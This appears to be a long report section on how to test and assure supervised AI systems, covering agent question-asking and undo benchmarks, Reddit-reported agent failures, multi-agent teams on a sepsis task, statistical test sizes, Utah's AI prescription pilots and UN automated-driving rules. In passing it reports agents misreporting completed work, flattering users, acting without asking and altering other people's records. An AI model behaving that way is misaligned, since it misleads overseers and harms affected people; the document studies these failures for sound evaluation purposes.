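An agent that asks instead of guessing gives its supervisor a chance to prevent an error. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents know when to ask. They took 300 programming and database tasks that leading models could usually solve, and removed or made unclear three to five essential facts in each. In one task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of quick. The agent could ask questions of a language model that simulated a person. If a question was about a missing fact, the model supplied it. Otherwise, the model replied that the question was irrelevant.

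The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved within three attempts.

| Model | Database, all facts given | Database, must ask | Programming, all facts given | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

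The drop is partly due to strict marking, because an agent that misses one gap fails the whole task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks. At that rate, an agent facing four gaps would ask about all of them only about 14 percent of the time. But no model asked about even half of the gaps in the programming tasks.

Asking about everything isn't the answer, since the supervisor has other work to do. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine precision, here the share of questions that were relevant, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent asked about:

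score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 0.8 but a precision of only 0.08, so its combined score is about 0.15. Recall and precision are worth reporting separately because they call for different remedies. In the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14 percent of the gaps, but 55 percent of its questions were relevant. Gemini asked about 59 percent of the gaps, but only 36 percent of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex would tell its supervisor too little, while Gemini would ask many irrelevant questions.

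Supervisors also can't answer every question at the start and then leave. Claude Opus 4.6 raised questions about 61 percent of the gaps when it could look at the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the task description. Most gaps became visible only after work began.

These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions, especially since Trinh and colleagues improved a smaller model's questions and results by training it for this skill. The simulated person in their tests was always available and always knew the answer, so testers should also check how an agent handles late and wrong replies.

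### Undoing

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey published in June, found 27 works on returning agents to an earlier state, none of which reported how often recovery succeeded. By October, *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) had measured how well agents recover from one common fault. Suppose an agent renews a subscription for $1,200. The payment service takes the money, but its confirmation never reaches the agent, which sees only that the request timed out. If the agent tries again, the customer may pay twice, and if it gives up, it may wrongly report that the payment failed.

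Sah and colleagues ran each task in pairs, once normally and once with the confirmation lost. The agents completed 2,406 of 2,880 normal runs, or 83.5 percent. In the faulty versions of those completed runs, they recovered correctly 1,124 times, or 46.7 percent. Leaving out tasks that an agent couldn't do normally is a good idea, because otherwise a low recovery score might only reflect that the agent couldn't do the task.

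When the system tried again, it duplicated the action in 53 percent of trials. The standard remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so that the service can recognise a repeat. With keys, correct recovery rose from 40 to 100 percent for subscription renewals and from 65 to 100 percent for wire transfers. Across all the tasks, though, the improvement was about 11 percentage points, and chance could explain it. Only three of the twelve services in the test could recognise the keys. So whether an agent can recover depends heavily on the services it uses, and a result from one company's systems may not hold for another's.

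The main study used two small Llama models, but Sah and colleagues report the same gap between normal work and recovery in commercial models. A more capable model might not help much if the software around it resends requests automatically.

Returning the agent to a saved checkpoint can cause duplicates too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a restored agent may repeat actions that have already affected the outside world, unless the system kept a record of them. The agent may also word the repeated request slightly differently, so the service treats it as new. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that the agent's memory of its surroundings may be out of date after a rollback. For example, it might look for a file that the rollback removed. The system in *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, while keeping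 a memory of earlier attempts.

Restoring a checkpoint can't undo some actions, such as sending an email that someone has already read. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a gym's booking system. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. A test of undoing should therefore compare everything the agent could have changed, including other people's records as well as the user's own files, before and after.

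### Which failures do people notice?

If an agent can't finish a job, its supervisor needs to know what it did, what it left undone and what is half finished, but the agent's report may be wrong. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 accounts of agents that handled a task in ways the user didn't expect. They sorted these into 23 kinds. The most common, at 15 percent, was an agent that kept running without making progress. In another 10 percent, the agent misreported what it had done. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so.

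Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios and rate how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Users generally expected the failures they rated as more serious to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Examples of these serious, hard-to-notice failures include taking a consequential step without asking and claiming to have done work that the agent hadn't done. Users rated needless requests for permission among the least serious failures, which is a reason to prefer an agent that asks slightly too often.

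These are opinions about written scenarios and don't show what people would notice at work. The correlation may also arise simply because people consider a failure more serious when they think they would miss it. Users also can't report failures they never discovered. Only one of 14 said an agent had exposed their information, which could mean either that such leaks are rare or that people seldom discover them.

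Asking staff whether their agent has failed recently is also a poor substitute for testing it, because their answers will be incomplete. At the start of the study, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, but 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it.

Planting failures would give better evidence. Testers could show supervisors a set of finished tasks, some with false reports, and count how many of those reports the supervisors catch. One group would see only the agent's summary, and another would also see a list of the files that actually changed. The file list resembles the screenshots or short replays that Mittal and colleagues recommend giving users instead of long logs. According to research that Richard and colleagues cite, people check agents selectively, which limits the usefulness of long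 logs. To test a handover, testers could stop the agent halfway, ask a colleague to finish the job using only the agent's account, and count the steps the colleague repeats or leaves out.

### Teams of agents that check less

Companies also divide work among several agents, and an agent may be less careful in a team than it is alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent split it into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent.

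The program had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but it couldn't do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated only 27 of those 28 and discharged everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore had to choose between missing too many sepsis cases and overspending.

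Teams made worse choices for the patients than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So a tester can't predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on another task.

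Srinivasan and colleagues favour diffusion of responsibility as the explanation. Each coding agent kept to its own part. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. That figure may be somewhat high because the language model that searched the transcripts for the behaviours already had each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for each finding. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model.

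Having the agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole program, and one coding agent was made responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any other agent's work. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 32 percentage points higher with this remedy than with an ordinary team.

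All the models came from Anthropic, and no person supervised the teams. A human supervisor might have received eight accurate reports of finished parts even though the whole program sent patients with sepsis home. Testers can check for this by planting a fault that appears only when the parts run together and recording whether any agent reports it to the supervisor. Richard and colleagues suggest planting faults in the messages between agents as well. They would draw these faults from an existing list of 14 ways such teams fail and track how far each one spreads before it is detected.

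## How much evidence is enough to put a system into use?

No amount of testing can show that a supervised system will never hurt anyone. The people deciding whether to use it can only ask how rare the tests have shown harm to be, and whether that is rare enough. The first question is mostly arithmetic, but answering it takes more tests than most people would guess.

### Runs without a failure

Suppose a hospital wants to show that its doctors and its warning tool together harm fewer than one patient in 10,000. It runs *n* trials, one patient each, and nobody comes to harm. If the true rate of harm is *p*, a single trial goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hospital needs a run so long that a system with a harm rate of *p* would have at most a 5 percent chance of a perfect result:

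(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

For small *p* this is about 3 ÷ *p*, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs 29,956 trials without a failure. Testers call this 95 percent confidence, meaning that a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would fail the test 95 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95 percent chance of being safe. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) applies the same reasoning to cars.

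Ten thousand trials without harm are not enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, because a system with exactly that rate has a 37 percent chance of getting through them without harming anyone. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proves more generally that if a car crashes too often, at a rate of *p*, a test with only 1 ÷ *p* samples will often fail to distinguish it from a car that never crashes.

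The formula also assumes that the hospital planned a single run. If the hospital instead restarts the test after each failure, with software changes that make no difference, a system whose failure rate is at the limit has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten attempts. A hospital that expects an occasional failure should plan for it from the start. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials to about 47,400.

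The trials must also be independent and typical of real use. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) warn that successive decisions by a car's safety monitor may be linked, so treating them as independent is at best an approximation. For example, 30,000 camera frames from one sunny drive are closer to one independent trial than to 30,000.

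Very rare harms require an enormous amount of testing. Human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that they do better. At the time, Waymo claimed 20 million. A fleet of 3,000 cars, the size Waymo reported in February 2026, could cover 275 million miles in about 15 months if each car drove 200 miles a day. But the cars would already be in use, and their software would change many times during those months.

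### Counting what testers already know

Testers usually have some evidence before a test begins, and conservative Bayesian inference lets them count it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes how the assessor states a few beliefs about the failure rate, considers every prior distribution that fits them, and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test run. Confidence here means the probability that the claim is true.

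Suppose an assessor is already 80 percent confident that an AI fails no more than once in 10,000 cases, and wants to be 95 percent confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000. The most pessimistic assumption is that the remaining 20 percent of the probability lies at a failure rate just above 1 in 1,000. The assessor then needs 1,731 trials without a failure, while the formula above requires 2,995. An assessor who starts at 90 percent confidence needs only 830, but one who starts at 50 percent needs 3,270, which is more than if the earlier evidence were ignored.

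For cars, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives an example in which this method cuts the required test driving from 275 million miles to 69 million. That saving depends on having no deaths during the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) found that if deaths occur at about the expected rate, every method needs a prohibitive number of miles. The starting confidence also needs evidence behind it, such as tests of an earlier version or a proof about the fallback. If it rests only on the developer's optimism, the method reduces the amount of testing without justification.

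### Splitting the risk

For a supervised system, testers can save far more by testing the machine and the supervisor's response to its errors separately:

P(harm) = P(AI fails) × P(supervisor misses it, given that the AI failed).

If the AI fails in fewer than one in 1,000 cases and supervisors miss fewer than one in ten of those failures, harm occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 cases.

| What testers want to show | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
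|---|---|
| AI and supervisor together cause harm less than once in 10,000 cases | 29,956 |
| AI fails less than once in 1,000 cases | 2,995 |
| Supervisors miss fewer than one in ten AI failures | 29 |

Testing the two parts takes about a tenth as many trials because testers inject the failures instead of waiting for them, but it gives less confidence in the combined result. Each result has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could reach 10 percent, leaving at least 90 percent confidence that both are right. To raise that to 95 percent, testers need 97.5 percent confidence in each result, which takes 3,688 ordinary cases and 36 injected failures, still only about an eighth of the 29,956 trials otherwise needed.

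*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) uses a version of this split, plus a third factor for the severity of harm, in a framework for deciding whether to authorise AI systems. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) shows why the supervisor's part is measurable. If a wrong output can do harm only when someone or something acts on it, testers can count how often that happens, and check how quickly people detect errors and whether the override works.

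An even split would take fewer trials still: 299 to show that the AI fails less than once in 100 cases, and another 299 to show that supervisors miss fewer than one failure in 100, though hardly any evidence suggests that people are that good. In the dermatology study that Liu analysed, participants who started with the right answer abandoned it 15 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, so even a miss rate of one in ten is ambitious.

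Good supervisors can also fail the test. A group that misses one failure in 20, half the rate the target allows, has only a 23 percent chance of catching all 29 injected failures. If testers plan for 46 failures and allow one miss, they get the same confidence, and the group's chance of passing rises to 32 percent.

The formula leaves out the harm that can result when a supervisor overrules an AI that was right. It also leaves out two sources of harm that Srivastava points out: misuse and systems working exactly as designed. Testers need to estimate these risks separately and add them.

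### Twenty-nine of which failures?

The saving depends on the 29 injected failures resembling real ones. Suppose 80 percent of a tool's real errors are obvious and doctors catch them all, while 20 percent are subtle and doctors miss 60 percent of those. The real miss rate is 12 percent, which is too high, but a tester who injects only obvious errors will see 29 catches out of 29. The injected errors should therefore match the mix of errors the AI makes in real use, including those that nobody noticed at the time, and the doctors being tested shouldn't know that an error is coming.

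Testers can't calculate how often a person and an AI will both miss a hazard from their separate miss rates alone, so those rates don't replace testing the two together. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an example in which a researcher working alone spots 80 percent of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70 percent. Multiplying the miss rates, 0.2 × 0.3, gives a joint failure rate of 6 percent, which is correct if the misses are unrelated. If the AI also misses every hazard the researcher misses, the joint rate is 20 percent. It could reach 30 percent if the researcher sees the AI's output and stops looking for anything the AI didn't flag.

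The paper supports its case with clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent. This is good evidence that AI can help doctors, but it doesn't show that the doctors' errors are unrelated to the AI's. The nurses followed misleading predictions on patients they could have judged correctly alone, which is a reason to expect that the errors are related. A sensible standard here is Srivastava's rule that a safeguard counts only if testers have shown that it works under realistic failure.

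### Simulation or the road?

A simulator can run a million trips overnight without endangering anyone. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* describes the idea of driving tens of billions of virtual miles to reach the statistically required totals. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* accepts that testing a complete system may be feasible where engineers have high confidence in a realistic simulation. Cummings, however, doubts that simulation alone can reveal some failures.

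Running more simulated trips doesn't reveal failures whose causes the simulator leaves out. Suppose a car fails once in 10,000 trips for reasons that the simulator models, and once in 5,000 for reasons that it doesn't, such as an odd reflection from wet tram rails. A billion simulated trips will measure the first rate very precisely but miss two thirds of the car's failures.

Simulation also depends on field data about how often hazards occur. If a hazard is assumed to occur once in 1,000 trips and the simulated car hits it 2 percent of the time, the estimated rate is one crash every 50,000 trips. If the hazard actually occurs once in 100 trips, the rate is one crash every 5,000, and the simulation alone would not reveal the error.

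Field testing has limits too. Salako and Muhammad note that if a safety monitor makes a car brake and nothing bad happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, often by simulation, and the answer depends on their model. The same is true when a safety driver takes over. Testers therefore need both road tests, to learn which situations occur and how often, and simulation, to repeat the dangerous ones.

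Testers can check whether a simulator is credible by using it to predict the results of track tests before running them. They should compare whether the car crashed, how far away it detected the dummy, what label it gave the dummy, when it braked and where it stopped. They should set the acceptable difference between predicted and actual results in advance, and hold back some scenarios from the engineers who tune the simulator. They can also check the simulator by replaying known crashes.

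An average over these comparisons can mislead. Suppose the simulator predicts the stopping point to within half a metre in 19 scenarios out of 20, but in the remaining one, set at dusk, the real car detects the dummy 15 metres later than predicted. The simulator may be fine for daylight, but nobody should use it to make claims about dusk. Similarly, Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash assumed ideal sensors, so they were useful evidence about braking but not about mislabelling.

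Simulation helps much more in measuring how often the AI fails than in measuring how often its human supervisors miss those failures. A credible simulator of the road doesn't credibly reproduce how a supervisor behaves. Testers can put real people in a driving simulator, but they can't run a million of those trials overnight.

### Assurance cases

By now the hospital may have 2,995 ordinary cases, 29 injected errors and a proof that the tool's fallback works. An assurance case sets out how these results together support using the tool. Richard and colleagues divide it into claims, evidence, and an argument for why evidence from a test applies to the system in use. One claim might be that doctors catch nine in ten of the tool's errors, and the evidence that they caught all 29 injected ones. For the argument, the hospital would have to explain why those errors were like real ones and why doctors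 would do as well on a busy night. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part of an assurance case for agents, and the same is probably true for most supervised systems.

The best defence of assurance cases is that people already rely on such arguments, usually without writing them down. Uber assumed that a trained driver would make up for its software's mistakes. If the company's managers had written down their reasons, a reviewer could have asked whether three weeks of training was evidence that a driver would stay attentive on her seventy-fourth trip along the same route. An assurance case can also combine proofs, statistics and track tests, which no single score can do.

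However, the people who write the case usually want the answer to be yes. Suppose the hospital has already paid for the tool when it asks an employee to write one. The employee looks for evidence that doctors catch errors, finds a study in which they did, and has no reason to look for the study in which nurses didn't. The finished document has evidence for every claim, but it only confirms a decision that managers have already made. Srivastava concedes that a system can satisfy all of R-BED's rules and still be unsafe.

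One remedy is to have outsiders argue against the developer's safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes counter-cases to Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims. In one, reviewers objected that the safety case relied on human oversight without specifying how it would work. They also rejected the comparison with supervising human employees, because AI systems work faster, can all make the same mistake at once, and may produce more than people can review. In another, reviewers argued that testing a model is not enough without also checking the developer's processes and organisation, as aviation and nuclear power require.

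Salako and Muhammad mention a newer approach, Assurance 2.0, which requires writers to address "defeaters", the reasons a claim might be false. Managers should also write down before the test which results would stop them from putting the system into use. Catching all 29 out of 29 doesn't justify their decision if they would have made the same one after five misses.

### How safe is safe enough?

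Even if testers knew the exact rate of harm, someone would still have to decide whether to accept it. One candidate threshold is the performance of a careful human driver who is sober, awake and watching the road. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* sets its limit as a fraction of the human failure rate, to allow for the machine's extra technical risks. Halving that fraction doubles the number of failure-free miles required in testing.

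This threshold is intuitive because we would blame a person who was less careful. But crash statistics include drunk and tired drivers, so there is no ready figure for careful ones. In medicine, careful people also disagree with each other. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides by the State of Utah, reports that clinicians reviewing an AI that renews prescriptions agreed with it about as often as they agreed with each other. Comparing these rates is reasonable when there is no certain right answer, but it can't detect a mistake that the AI and the clinicians share.

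A second option is to require only that the system does better than current practice, which includes tired drivers and patients who get no care. This could save the most lives, because people are also harmed while waiting for a better system. Whether a system meets this standard can also be tested in a proper experiment, as the Swedish mammography trial showed. However, a better total can hide a worse result for some people. If a fleet of cars cut total road deaths from 100 to 80 but raised pedestrian deaths from 10 to 30, it would pass, even though pedestrians would have good reason to object.

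The third candidate, "no unreasonable risk", can deal with this because assessors judge each hazard separately. According to Salako and Muhammad, the car safety standard ISO 21448 applies it to harm caused by the limits of what a system can do, rather than by broken parts. But it sets no numerical limit, and a company and an injured pedestrian are unlikely to agree on one.

A combination seems better than any of these alone. The system as a whole should at least beat current practice, and it should also meet separate limits on harms that a better average can't excuse. Srivastava allows for such limits by including prohibitions that no business benefit can outweigh. One limit for a robotaxi could be that it never drives off after a collision until it has located everyone nearby. The National Academies want manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use, instead of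 leaving investigators to find out after accidents.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

If developers can't gather enough evidence about a system before it goes into use, they can introduce it in stages. In *The Right Stuff for AI*, O'Connor recommends doing this the way flight testers do. They begin in the conditions they understand best, with little more than a take-off and a landing, and move step by step towards the aircraft's limits. The results are then used to set limits for ordinary pilots.

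Utah is trying a version of this with prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. The AI works from photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and can choose only from approved topical treatments. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it. In the next stage, which runs to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily afterwards. After that stage, a doctor checks a sample every week.

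The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives somewhat different rules. At first, two doctors must approve every prescription. A pilot can apply for lighter review after doctors have agreed with the AI at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases, and the AI has missed no "hard stops", such as a patient who is pregnant or under 18. The last stage is a monthly audit of at least 10 percent of cases. The office rightly insists that pilots advance on evidence rather than on schedule.

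After 100 patients with no wrong prescription, the true error rate could still be almost 3 percent. At that rate, the next 500 patients would receive about 15 wrong prescriptions, with no doctor to stop them in advance. Many people would accept that for a skin cream if a doctor checked the next day, but they shouldn't accept it for a heart drug. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company limits its exposure early on and safe operation then justifies relying on the system for longer.

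Agreement between the AI and doctors is weaker evidence. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations. If doctors disagreed with four of the first 100, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 9 percent. To be 95 percent confident that it was below 5 percent, the pilot would need 181 patients with no more than four disagreements. If the doctors saw the AI's choice before writing down their own, some of the agreement may also be due to automation bias.

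A record of no missed hard stops may be even weaker evidence. If only five of the first 500 patients should have triggered one, and the AI caught all five, it could still miss up to 45 percent of such patients. Testers can lower that limit with little effort by submitting invented patients who should trigger a hard stop. If the AI caught all of them, 29 would be enough to lower it to 10 percent. The office says that outside auditors stress-test the pilots' safeguards, and those tests would be a good time to submit the invented patients.

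Checking random samples is a slow way to find a recurring fault. Suppose the AI treats 100 patients a week, a doctor checks ten of them at random, and one patient in 100 gets the wrong treatment. The doctor would need 30 weeks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, and by then about 30 patients would have had the wrong treatment. The doctor would probably find the fault sooner by also checking the cases in which the AI was least confident, but not if the AI was confident in the wrong treatments.

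Utah has already tightened one such rule. Its earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, lets an AI renew existing prescriptions. At first the pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs needs its own 250. According to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after about three months a doctor or other licensed practitioner still authorised every request, nobody had reported a serious incident, and there was not yet robust evidence of benefit. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board urged the office to suspend that pilot.

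The acne pilot can also return to an earlier stage. After a severe adverse event, the AI must stop prescribing on its own and doctors must again review every prescription. This fallback affects the whole service and needs testing like any other. At 1,000 prescriptions a week and three minutes each, one doctor could check a 10 percent sample in five hours. Having two doctors review every prescription would take 100 hours of their combined time. Unless the company has those doctors ready, patients will wait in a queue.

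### When evidence expires

The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla lasts 12 months. A fixed term forces a review, but evidence can go out of date much sooner. Srivastava proposes that testers attach to each result the exact version of the system, an expiry date, and a list of what the result depends on. A change then invalidates only the results that depend on what changed. If Nolla replaced the model that reads photographs, it would have to repeat the tests of how well the AI grades acne. It could keep the test of the rule that blocks patients under 18, as long as that rule ran in separate code. If it changed only the screen that doctors see, it would have to repeat the tests of the doctors but not those of the AI.

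This is more practical than repeating every test after every update, but Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that it works. It relies on someone knowing what depends on what, which is hard with a retrained neural network. Richard and colleagues treat the decision to use an agent as one managers keep making, because some of the evidence can come only from use. They want the conditions for expiry set in advance and a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

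The records from use have to be detailed enough to support that decision. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a safety monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, two false alarms and two missed hazards. If the log recorded only the total, an assessor couldn't tell how many of the four errors were missed hazards. They show that even an assessor who tries to use such data cautiously can become dangerously overconfident.

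The hospital's test used only 29 injected errors, so the hospital could repeat it every few months with different doctors to check whether their attention had slipped. Rechecking the AI itself takes thousands of cases. Ordinary use can supply them, but only if someone also examines a random sample of the cases in which nobody noticed anything wrong.

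## What do regulators and standards require?

Utah negotiated its conditions with one company at a time. Regulators who write rules for a whole industry have to decide in advance what evidence every developer must provide. Their rules can be compared on whether they require developers to test what happens when the system fails, whether they require real supervisors to take part in the tests, and whether they set a pass mark that every system must reach.

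### Cars: a safety case instead of a driving test

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two texts on automated driving with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve a type of car before anyone can sell it. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can choose whether to turn into law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that decides it can't turn the template into law must explain why to the forum in writing. The law firm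 Sidley predicts in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations.

UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but a summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. January is the more likely date for UN Regulation No. 185 because countries normally have six months to object to a new UN Regulation.

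Both texts cover systems that do all the driving under stated conditions, such as on motorways in dry weather. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling hazards from the first design until the last car leaves the road. Auditors from inside and outside the company check it periodically. The manufacturer must also test the car in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and show that the simulator is credible. The results go into a safety case, which must show that the car poses no unreasonable risk. An authority reviews the safety case and can ask for demonstrations or further tests. Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them, record data and report safety problems.

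Several of these steps deal with failure. The manufacturer has to provide a safe fallback, and authorities audit its scenarios to see whether they cover the conditions it could reasonably foresee. The manufacturer chooses which failures to cause, and the authority decides whether that choice was good enough, because the rules don't prescribe fixed test procedures such as covering the lidar at 60 mph and timing the stop.

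The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which is the closest the rules come to a pass mark. Sidley notes that they set no quantitative performance requirements. One provision says only that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision". Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies the comparison with a human driver, and does not favour any one approach. One company might compare its crash rate with that of sober drivers, while another might compare its braking with a computer model of an alert driver in 500 scenarios, and a car that passed one comparison could fail the other.

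The drafters chose this deliberately. In March 2026, their Japanese co-chair told the forum that the texts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, recorded the statement in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### Were the drafters right to leave out a pass mark?

AAMVA (2026), the association of American officials who license drivers and register vehicles, told NHTSA that rules should set what an automated car must achieve and leave the choice of sensors and algorithms to engineers. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy, similarly welcomed rules that don't depend on the technology or the type of vehicle. These are good reasons not to prescribe a design,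 but rules can still include a pass mark. For example, an inspector could fail a car under a rule that it must stop before hitting a dummy when traveling at 30 mph, whatever sensors it uses.

A better reason is that a fixed test covers only a small sample of the situations a car will meet, and a manufacturer that knows the sample can tune its car to pass. Another is that a motorway lorry and a town-centre shuttle need different tests. The texts also had to work both for countries that approve cars in advance and for countries that let manufacturers certify their own. The carmakers' association OICA praised them for bridging the two systems.

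That link is weaker in the United States. Sidley notes that US law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. Manufacturers that certify their own cars need tests whose results they can't easily dispute, because no authority reviews their safety cases before the cars go on sale.

The sharpest criticism is of an earlier law with a similar approach, the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving. The regulation limits the conditions in which a car may drive itself, requires scenario tests of the whole car's behaviour, and relies on monitoring after sale. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) concludes that approval moves the uncertainty about how the cars will behave onto the road without ever resolving it, which makes members of the public subjects in an experiment that has no end.

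This is a fair description, but an experiment on public roads is hard to avoid, because some problems show up only there. Regulators can control its terms, such as how many cars take part, who sees the results, and which result would stop the experiment. The FIA, a world federation of motoring organisations, takes a milder view of the new rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). It calls them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" and wants them to change as evidence comes in.

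In practice, two authorities could disagree about the same safety case. Because countries recognise each other's approvals, a manufacturer could apply to the authority it expects to be more lenient and then sell the car in the stricter country too. AAMVA wanted independent reviewers to check safety cases and manufacturers to publish summaries, which would let outsiders compare decisions. In October, governments and industry began holding workshops to share interpretations of the rules. China has been writing a national regulation that adds more detailed provisions to the UN text.

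Some of the gaps are drafting errors. According to a British paper from September, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation No. 185 contains requirements with no instructions for assessing them, and instructions for assessing things it doesn't require. An authority has to invent its own check for any requirement that lacks instructions.

The safety case seems the right main instrument, because no list of tests could replace it. But a few fixed tests would make it much stronger. They could cover hazards that regulators already know any automated car must handle, such as a person lying under the car after a collision, the loss of a main sensor, or a driver who doesn't respond. Regulators should refuse approval to a car that fails any of these tests, and should still require a convincing safety case for a car that passes them all.

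### New models and old approvals

A safety case is easier to write for a car whose driving software has separate parts, because engineers can argue that each one is safe. Some newer cars use a single neural network for everything from perception to decisions, an approach called end-to-end driving. Japan warned in October that it is hard to see why such a network makes a decision, to reproduce a failure or to find the cause of a crash. It proposed listing the problems before deciding whether these cars need their own requirements.

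The Netherlands suggested regulating how companies manage their AI. Auditors would check a company's procedures for handling data, training and testing models, and controlling changes. The authority would then not need special AI tests for each product or a new approval for each updated model. This would suit developers who update their software every few weeks. But an audit of procedures doesn't show that a retrained network still stops for school buses. If authorities stop approving each update, they should at least require the company to repeat a fixed set of tests and keep the results.

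Monitoring could also warn of trouble before people die. The European Commission presented research on warning signs such as following too closely. The research used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. At separating crashes from normal driving, following distance had an AUROC of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing, and time to collision (how soon two vehicles would hit if neither changed speed) had an AUROC of 0.832. These measures are useful for comparing fleets, but crashes are so rare that most individual alarms would be false. The records also came from human drivers, whose warning signs may differ from those of automated driving systems.

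### Is the fallback user ready?

The UN rules distinguish cars that need a fallback user from cars that don't. A fallback user is a person on board who must take over when asked. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security software, explains that a car that needs a fallback user must check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

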